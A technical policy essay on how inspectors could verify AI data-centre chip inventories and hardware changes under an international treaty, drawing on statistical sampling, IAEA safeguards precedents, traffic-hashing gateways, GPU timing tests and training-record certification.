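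Both kinds of enclosure can make cooling harder. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts, so an enclosure that adds 0.01°C of thermal resistance per watt would make the chip run up to 7°C hotter unless the operator improved the cooling. Repairs are also harder, because a technician can't reach a faulty part without breaking the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest either allowing regular maintenance or designing systems to keep working after some parts fail. Allowing maintenance would require trusted workshops to open and reseal the units, while tolerating failures would require the operator to buy spare capacity.

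A tamper-responsive enclosure can also destroy a chip by mistake. If 0.1% of enclosures gave a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100, worth about $3 million. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that added cost becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the system, and 20% if it has high-level support. The cluster's chips would be worth about $3 billion in total, so 5% would be about $150 million.

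### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can learn a lot about a large cluster from a small random sample. Suppose the operator has altered d of its N chips, and inspectors examine n of the N at random. Each altered chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping inspection. If d is small compared with N, the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d, so the chance of finding at least one is:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^d

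Rearranging this gives the number of chips to inspect:

n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

For a cluster of 100,000 chips and a 95% chance of detection, the results are:

| Altered chips | Chips to inspect | Time for ten inspectors, at 15 minutes a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,900 | 81 working days |
| 100 | 2,950 | 9 working days |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1 working day |

Sampling therefore works best against cheating that involves many chips. If an operator had sold 2,400 chips and put dead cards in their place, inspectors would need to examine only about 125 to have a 95% chance of finding a dead card. Sampling works poorly against an operator that has altered a few chips to relay data between clusters. But a much lower chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. If 20% is enough, inspectors would need to examine about 220 chips to have that chance of finding one of 100 altered chips.

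The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, they need to examine twice as many chips, or 5,900 instead of 2,950 when 100 are altered. The operator must also be unable to predict the sample, so inspectors should draw it after they arrive. With a day's notice, the operator could move genuine chips into the chosen slots.

Sampling whole servers is convenient but can make altered chips harder to find. If the operator has put its 100 altered chips in 13 servers, inspecting 369 servers would cover about 2,950 chips but have only a 32% chance of finding at least one of the 13. Sampling the same number of chips individually would keep the chance at 95%, but inspectors would have to open about 2,700 servers.

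Repeated visits help if the alterations remain in place. A monthly sample of 300 chips has a 26% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips, and 12 monthly samples have a 97% chance. However, the operator may finish a prohibited training run within those 12 months.

Random sampling is a poor way to look for a few illicit cables. If four of a cluster's 200,000 cables joined two groups of chips that the operator had declared separate, inspectors would have to test about 105,000 cables for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. Examining every place where cables can pass between the two groups' halls would be much quicker.

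### Chips that are not on the list

Inspectors who sample from the operator's list cannot find a chip that isn't on it, even if they examine all 100,000 entries. They need to choose locations at random instead, because every chip has a physical location, whether or not the operator declared it.

Suppose a building has 2,000 rack positions. The operator declares that 1,389 hold its 100,000 chips and the other 611 are empty or hold storage and network equipment. If it has hidden 300 undeclared chips in five of the 611, inspectors would need to look at about 275 of the 611 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. Since a glance inside a rack takes little time, they might as well look at all 611. They should also count every chip in the declared racks they open, in case the operator has added undeclared chips there.

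The inspectors need a floor plan that the operator cannot edit, such as one drawn from their own measurements. Otherwise, the operator could leave a room off the plan just as it left out the chips.

A floor plan doesn't help inspectors find chips in an undeclared building. *If Anyone Builds It* says intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s, but that it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and that sites with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart are less confident that secret data centres can be found and would rather track chips from the factory onwards. A site at the 16-chip threshold in some treaty proposals would need only two servers, so inspectors would probably depend on sales records or an informant to find it.

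### How the IAEA verifies nuclear designs

The IAEA's verification of nuclear facility designs is the closest working precedent. A state that has agreed to IAEA safeguards fills in a questionnaire on each facility's layout, equipment, flow of nuclear material and other features. The agency examines the answers and then visits the facility to check them. The state must keep the information up to date and declare any change relevant to safeguards early enough for the agency to adjust its checks.

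The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its director general's report on Iran, describes a routine example from early June 2026, when inspectors examined recently updated questionnaires for three reactor units at Bushehr and visited the plant to verify its design.

The state is responsible for the declaration, and the agency does not need to approve the design. The arrangement therefore resembles self-certification with audits, although it also covers states that may be trying to hide a weapons programme.

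In-person inspection has also caught a change much like undeclared rewiring. *Iran has made 'substantial change' at nuclear site, says UN* (Johnston, 2023) reports that Iran had connected two cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, at its Fordow plant in a way substantially different from what it had declared. Iran informed the UN's nuclear agency only after an inspection in January 2023. A correct list of centrifuges would not have revealed the problem, because the change was in how they were connected.

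### Iran and the deadline for declaring a facility

Iran and the IAEA have long disagreed about how early a state must declare a new facility. The original version of the rule, Code 3.1, normally let a state wait until 180 days before the facility first received nuclear material. The modified version requires the state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build the facility or authorises its construction, whichever comes first.

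Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the original. When it disclosed the Fordow plant in 2009, it argued that it had met the older deadline. The agency held that a state cannot change the arrangement on its own. Iran applied the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

Among states with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran did not apply the modified rule as of June 2026, according to the IAEA. The agency had received no early design information for the new reactors Iran had publicly announced. That month its board adopted a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The resolution stressed that the modified rule is a legal obligation and that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement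 unilaterally.

A declaration is also of limited use if nobody can visit the site. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the inspection never took place. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

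An old inventory can also become useless if inspectors lose access. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have not been able to enter Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and the agency can no longer provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran has.

### What carries over to data centres

A regulator could copy the questionnaire, the duty to declare certain changes in advance, and the visits to check both. For a cluster, the questionnaire should cover halls, rack positions and connections as well as chips. The deadline for declaring a change should depend on when construction or rewiring begins, because a deadline tied to the start of training might leave inspectors no time to look.

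The main difference from nuclear inspections is that hardware in a cluster changes faster. The IAEA verifies the Bushehr nuclear plant every quarter, but a cluster with 17 chip replacements a day would have about 1,500 between quarterly visits. Inspectors would need seals, cameras or signed records to cover the months between visits. Past work with uranium can also leave particles that inspectors collect on swabs, while a rewired network may show no trace of its earlier wiring.

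Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium gas, which inspectors must measure. Each chip can have its own identity and key, and inspectors could also check an operator's inventory against the chip makers' records.

### Inspections in the draft treaty

The treaty on the book's website would ban the development of superintelligent AI, which the book argues would kill everyone. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency to carry out inspections. The drafters describe the text as illustrative and its numbers as guesses. Several articles would affect hardware changes at any site with computing power above that of 16 H100s:

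| Provision | Effect on a cluster with 17 chip replacements a day |
|---|---|
| Each country updates a register of chips, serial numbers and connections at least every 90 days | The register could be out of date by about 1,500 replacements |
| The agency receives 14 days' notice of a planned chip transfer and may observe it | The operator would need about 240 spares on site to cover the wait |
| A broken chip counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction | Failures could add about 6,100 chips to the official total in a year if the agency certified none |
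| The agency continuously verifies how each site uses its chips, for example with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras | Inspectors already on site could witness repairs |
| The agency can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours | The operator would have time to change cables or firmware first |

The draft does not specify who certifies an individual replacement, or whether moving a spare from a storeroom to a server counts as a transfer. It allows emergency transfers before the agency is notified, with verification afterwards. It also bans the resale of parts from broken chips without the agency's permission, which could interfere with the normal return of faulty chips to the maker for repair.

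The 24-hour access rule applies to "challenge inspections", which a majority of the agency's executive council must approve. The draft limits them to 20 per country each year. During the 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. An operator would therefore find it hard to remove thousands of chips, but much easier to undo illicit wiring.

The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, perhaps partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. A scheme for clusters should therefore not depend on challenge inspections alone. Random routine visits do not require anyone to accuse the operator.

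### Objections to inspections

Operators fear that inspectors will learn trade secrets, since the layout of a cluster can show how a company trains its models. The treaty's drafters respond by citing the IAEA, whose staff must keep what they learn confidential and can face criminal penalties for leaks. The treaty would also limit inspectors' reports to what is relevant to compliance. An operator could reduce the risk further by covering unrelated equipment and letting inspectors use devices that read only chip identities. These measures would not fully protect the network layout, because inspectors have to see the wiring to check it.

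Governments may object more strongly, especially if a data centre serves their armed forces or intelligence agencies. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but its drafters acknowledge that other countries might consider this unfair. Both the inspected country and the country requesting a challenge inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. This protects against spies but lets the inspected country delay, so the agency would keep lists of approved inspectors.

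Declaring a site can also make it easier to attack. Iran agreed in 2015 to keep its working enrichment centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, and Israel and the United States bombed both in June 2025. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that Iran now refuses to discuss wider monitoring while it faces threats of further attacks. The drafters regard the ability to strike concentrated equipment as an advantage in a crisis, but a government may see it as a reason not to declare its data centres. They also point out that the largest sites are hard to hide anyway. Declaring those sites would reveal little about their location, though inspecting them could still reveal details useful to an attacker.

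A treaty cannot guarantee access, as Iran's case shows, but it can set a consequence for refusal. The draft requires chips to be switched off if the agency cannot adequately verify their use. But the agency needs inspectors or other evidence to confirm that the chips are off, so a country that keeps everyone out could ignore this rule too. Other governments would then have to rely on intelligence, sanctions or force.

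Cost is a weaker objection for large clusters. If inspectors opened 300 eight-chip servers for an hour each, a 100,000-chip cluster would lose 2,400 chip-hours, or 0.1% of its daily output. Staff would cost more over time, but keeping inspectors on site has a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Two inspectors could review a day's chip replacements and still have time for random checks.

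## Checking the cluster from its traffic and behaviour

Certificates are only as reliable as the keys and chips behind them, and inspectors cannot watch every rack all year. Some researchers therefore argue that a verifier should rely as little as possible on certificates and trusted chips, and instead measure what the cluster does. Computation takes time, memory and electricity regardless of what an operator writes in a repair record.

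The argument is strongest between rival states. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single check on a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A scheme that needs a chip both sides trust might therefore never start.

However, most measurements show what chips do, not which chips the operator has. For hardware changes, they usually provide indirect evidence.

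### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway between the cluster and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. All data entering or leaving the cluster passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet that could carry hidden messages, and sends packets on a fixed schedule.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of each group of packets' contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
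4. The operator stores the full contents.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to separate machines, which repeat the original computation and check that the result gives the same hash.

The hashes commit the operator to its record, because different data would not match them.

The gateway contains no processor that both sides must trust. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The gateway makes the random values in step 2 by combining a secret number from each side. Each side locks in its number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. The gateway writes 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 from the operator and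 0110 from the verifier would give 1101.

To re-run the work, the operator has to know which customer requests each hash covers. Suppose the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and the model gives one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the separate machines need both requests to check it. These machines could be kept in a sealed room at the operator's site so that customers' data would not leave. Each side would run its own computer there, and they would compare results.

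As with physical inspections, the verifier can learn a lot from a small random sample. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 re-runs give the verifier a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of re-runs needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the cluster produces. But re-runs can only expose a prohibited computation after it has happened, not prevent it.

### Speed, storage and limits of the gateway

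For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate an output of 200 million tokens a second, or about 320 gigabits a second. One programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash about 410 gigabits a second using about 13% of its capacity. Over a year, the verifier would need to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes, and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing packets in larger groups would greatly reduce the storage the verifier needs. It would also protect customers' privacy, because a verifier could guess the content behind the hash of a single token.

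The researchers have not built the device. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow for this cluster, although other teams have built similar traffic-cleaning equipment that runs at 100 gigabits a second. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

The largest technical gap is that repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same output. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, which could conceal information. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits a second in its output, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Recent work on exactly repeatable computation may close much of this gap if operators also log how they grouped requests and which software versions they ran.

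The design also covers mainly customer traffic, not the data that chips exchange during training. It assumes the gateway is the only way out of the cluster, which inspectors would have to confirm. Finding undeclared hardware is explicitly outside its scope.

The traffic record could still contradict a false inventory. At the paper's assumed rate of 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, 100,000 GPUs can produce at most 200 million tokens a second. If the gateway recorded a steady 230 million, the operator must have either faster chips than it declared or about 15,000 more of them. A low total would not show whether the inventory is accurate, because chips may be idle or training.

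A verifier could also check repair records by comparing interruptions in the traffic with the operator's fault reports. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the recorded data for suspicious failure rates. If the operator reported 40 failed accelerators in a week but the traffic showed no interruptions, spares might explain the difference, but the verifier would have a reason to examine the 40 chips.

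### Timing and memory tests

A verifier can also test GPUs directly. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signs of use that remain visible even if the operator has altered both the GPU's firmware and the host computer. They give the GPU a task that requires a known amount of work, check the answer and measure how long it took.

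| Test | What the GPU does | What a slow answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Tries inputs until one gives a hash below a target | Other work is using its processors or memory |
| Delay puzzle | Squares a large number many times, in steps that must follow one another | Other work is using its general-purpose circuits |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies large matrices | Other work is using the circuits on which AI models mostly run |
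| Memory test | Hashes random data that should be in the GPU's own memory | The data is somewhere else |

The hash puzzle involves luck, so one answer reveals little. If the GPU makes R attempts a second and each succeeds with probability p, the average time is:

1 / (R × p)

For example, a GPU that makes a million attempts a second, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of success, needs 10 seconds on average to find an answer. If other work takes up half its capacity, it needs 20 seconds. Individual times vary widely, and Monfared and colleagues recommend using about 20 answers or more. The average of 20 times typically varies by about 22%, so a doubling of the average would stand out.

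The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers placed 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and asked for a hash of it at unpredictable times. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead. Running a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU also caused a visible delay, because the model and the test data did not both fit in its memory.

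The test uses little extra power, but the 60 gigabytes it needs is three-quarters of the memory of a standard H100. An operator could hardly give up that much on a chip in production. The test would suit pre-approved spares much better, since they are supposed to be idle. A spare that repeatedly responded late might already be in use.

These tests could also reveal when a chip listed in the inventory is missing or slower than declared. If all the listed chips had to answer at once, the verifier would get a minimum count, even for A100s, which cannot produce Nvidia's signed reports. But the experiments tested individual T4 and H100 GPUs, so they don't show how well this would work across a cluster. Monfared and colleagues also describe a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences. It identifies a GPU's model but not the individual chip, so it could not distinguish a failed chip from a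 replacement of the same model.

The researchers designed the tests to catch a dishonest operator, but their experiments mostly measured interference from ordinary AI models. They did not calculate how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a violation, and they leave open how an operator might adapt. A regulator should therefore treat a late answer as a reason to investigate, not to impose a fine.

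### Recognising a GPU from its timing

Alpay and Alpay try to recognise the hardware itself. A GPU contains dozens of small processors, some closer than others to a given part of its memory. Their program maps the chip by measuring how many clock cycles each processor takes to read from different regions of memory. It then puts a summary of the map and several hashes into a "topology certificate", which a verifier can check without a GPU. The program needs no special access, so anyone who rents the chip can run it.

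The tests covered five rented GPUs, each a different model. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, the map typically varied by only 0.09 cycles. It also differed between GPU generations. An older V100 showed no division in its memory system. An H200's processors fell into two groups of 66, and reading across the divide took about 31 extra cycles. A B200's fell into two groups of 74, with about 30 extra cycles. If the operator's record listed an H200 in slot 4 but the map showed no division, the record would probably name the wrong model.

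Evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is much weaker. The program sorted measurements from two chips with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 processors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting processors. For chips of the same model, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others.

This matters for repairs because a failed chip and its replacement are usually the same model. If the method worked on chips of the same model, a verifier could record chip A's map while A was in service. If A later turned up in another data centre, the verifier could use the map to contradict a certificate that the operator had destroyed it. The verifier would still need permission to run the program there.

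The certificate can include a rough location too. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply's round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

A reply in 0.79 milliseconds means the chip is within 79 kilometres of the place measuring it. Alpay and Alpay combined measurements from 168 places to locate the B200 to within 44 kilometres of its claimed site and rule out all 11 false locations they considered. A coarser test of a machine in Sofia could not rule out Reykjavik. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away.

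The study treats the cloud provider as potentially dishonest but reports no test in which a provider tried to deceive the program. The false locations were only points on a map, and no one had moved a GPU to them. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the method is not tamper-proof and that a provider can refuse to run it.

### Certifying a training run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that certifies the training process instead of the hardware, by creating a chain of signed records while a model trains. For each update to the model, the system records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the model's parameters before and after. It also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the declared procedure leads from one state to the next. A verifier can later ask whether the trainer used a particular piece of data.

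If 300 updates broke the declared procedure, repeating a random 1% of all updates would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The fingerprints provide a second check by linking each update to the next. The researchers tried to alter a model with 100 million parameters without changing its fingerprint, but the system detected every altered model whose results they plot.

Earlier methods were often too slow for large models. In tests on two GPUs, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters with Witnesses took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If a cluster of 100,000 chips slowed down by the same factor of 1.19, it would lose the output of about 16,000 chips.

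Training Witnesses certifies training steps and data, not hardware. An operator that declared 1,000 chips could train on 1,300 and still produce a valid record. A verifier can use the record to check an inventory if it also knows how long the run took. A run of 10^25 operations in 30 days needs about 9,600 chips that each average 400 trillion operations a second. If the operator had declared only 5,000 such chips, either the inventory or the stated duration would be wrong.

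The method runs part of its record-keeping program on the trainer's computers, in a form disguised to make it hard to analyse or alter. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate this part, reuse its code elsewhere or modify it without invalidating the record. They call this an engineering assumption. Their formal proofs rely instead on a cryptographically secure way to confirm that the right program ran. A regulator should be cautious about the practical version, because a cluster operator would have months to study the program on its own machines.

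### Six layers of evidence

Because each method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends combining six "largely independent" layers of verification. Baker and colleagues designed them for rules on AI models, data and code, but each could also provide evidence about hardware changes:

| Layer | Possible evidence about a hardware change |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The identity and firmware of a chip that answers a challenge |
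| Network taps | Data passing between declared chips and an undeclared one |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | More chips at work than the inventory lists |
| Whistleblower programmes | A technician's report that a "failed" chip was working |
| Interviews with staff | Conflicting accounts of the same repair |
| National intelligence | A data centre that the operator never declared |

Power meters can reveal chips that certificates miss, because an undeclared chip uses electricity whether or not it has a key. If a cluster of 1,000 H100s secretly had 300 more, they could draw another 210 kilowatts at 700 watts each. In a cluster of 100,000, however, 30 undeclared chips would add only 0.03% to the GPUs' power use, too little to stand out from normal variation. Baker and colleagues focus on the use of thousands of chips for several months, so their layers are better suited to finding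 large violations than one false repair record.

Several layers, like several signers, help less if they fail together. Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, but the two groups fail independently of each other, the chance is 0.5², or 25%.

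Some of these layers share weaknesses. Network taps and analogue sensors both need trustworthy computers to analyse their data, so one flaw in those computers could affect both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both work less well when only a few loyal employees know about the violation. If a verifier compares every measurement with the same false inventory, the measurements may all appear to agree. Before counting two layers as separate, a regulator should ask whether one broken device, corrupt supplier or false document could undermine both.

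Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, while interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation.

### When a measurement contradicts a certificate

Suppose a certificate lists chip B as an H100 in slot 4, but B completes a timing test too slowly. The operator may have installed a different model. B may also be overheating or busy with legitimate work, or a recent firmware update may have changed its timing. A scheme needs a procedure for such cases, agreed in advance.

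False alarms could easily outnumber real violations. In a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10 false certificates, a test that detects 95% of false certificates but also flags 0.1% of honest ones would raise about 110 alarms, of which only 9 or 10 would be real. If the verifier repeated the test on the flagged chips, and the errors were independent, about 9 real cases would remain and probably no false alarms.

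Errors are not always independent, though. If a tenth of the false alarms came from a lasting cause, such as poor cooling, about 10 of them would recur in the second test. More than half of the remaining alarms would then be false. The verifier should therefore repeat the test and also run a different kind.

The procedure could have four steps, with deadlines that the regulator sets in advance:

| Step | What happens | When to stop |
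|---|---|---|
| Re-test | The verifier sends a new challenge at an unpredictable time, tries a second method and tests its own equipment on a chip known to be genuine | The new results agree with the certificate and the verifier finds the cause of the first alarm |
| Ask for an explanation | The operator supplies fault logs, repair records and temperature data, for example within two working days | Evidence from outside the operator's own records supports the explanation |
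| Inspect | An inspector opens the server, identifies the chip and examines a random sample of similar repairs | The inspector finds the declared chip and a harmless cause |
| Escalate | The regulator widens the inspection, withdraws the operator's right to certify its own changes, or imposes a penalty | The operator accounts for the hardware and the regulator is satisfied that the problem will not recur |

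The operator should not remove or replace the chip while the question is open, except in an emergency. The inventory should show the entry as disputed, and the verifier should keep the original result even if a later test passes. Without the original results, nobody could notice a pattern such as the same server failing every month and recovering before each inspection.

Some mismatches should go straight to inspection. A late response from one chip can wait for a second test, but if 300 chips stop responding on the same night, they may be leaving the country. Evidence of a new link between two clusters is also urgent, because the operator could finish a prohibited run or remove the cable within days.

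A pattern of alarms can justify an inspection even when each alarm has a plausible explanation. If a cluster normally produces 100 false alarms a day and they are independent, the daily number will typically vary by only about 10. A sustained rise to 150 warrants an inspection, although a faulty software update could be the cause. To learn the normal rate, the regulator needs a trial period on clusters whose contents inspectors have already checked.

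An honest mistake may need only a dated correction. However, Baker and colleagues note that a regime can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation does, and can make the refusal itself a breach. An operator then gains no advantage by blocking a test that might prove its certificate false. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement where the verification equipment can restrict the chips.
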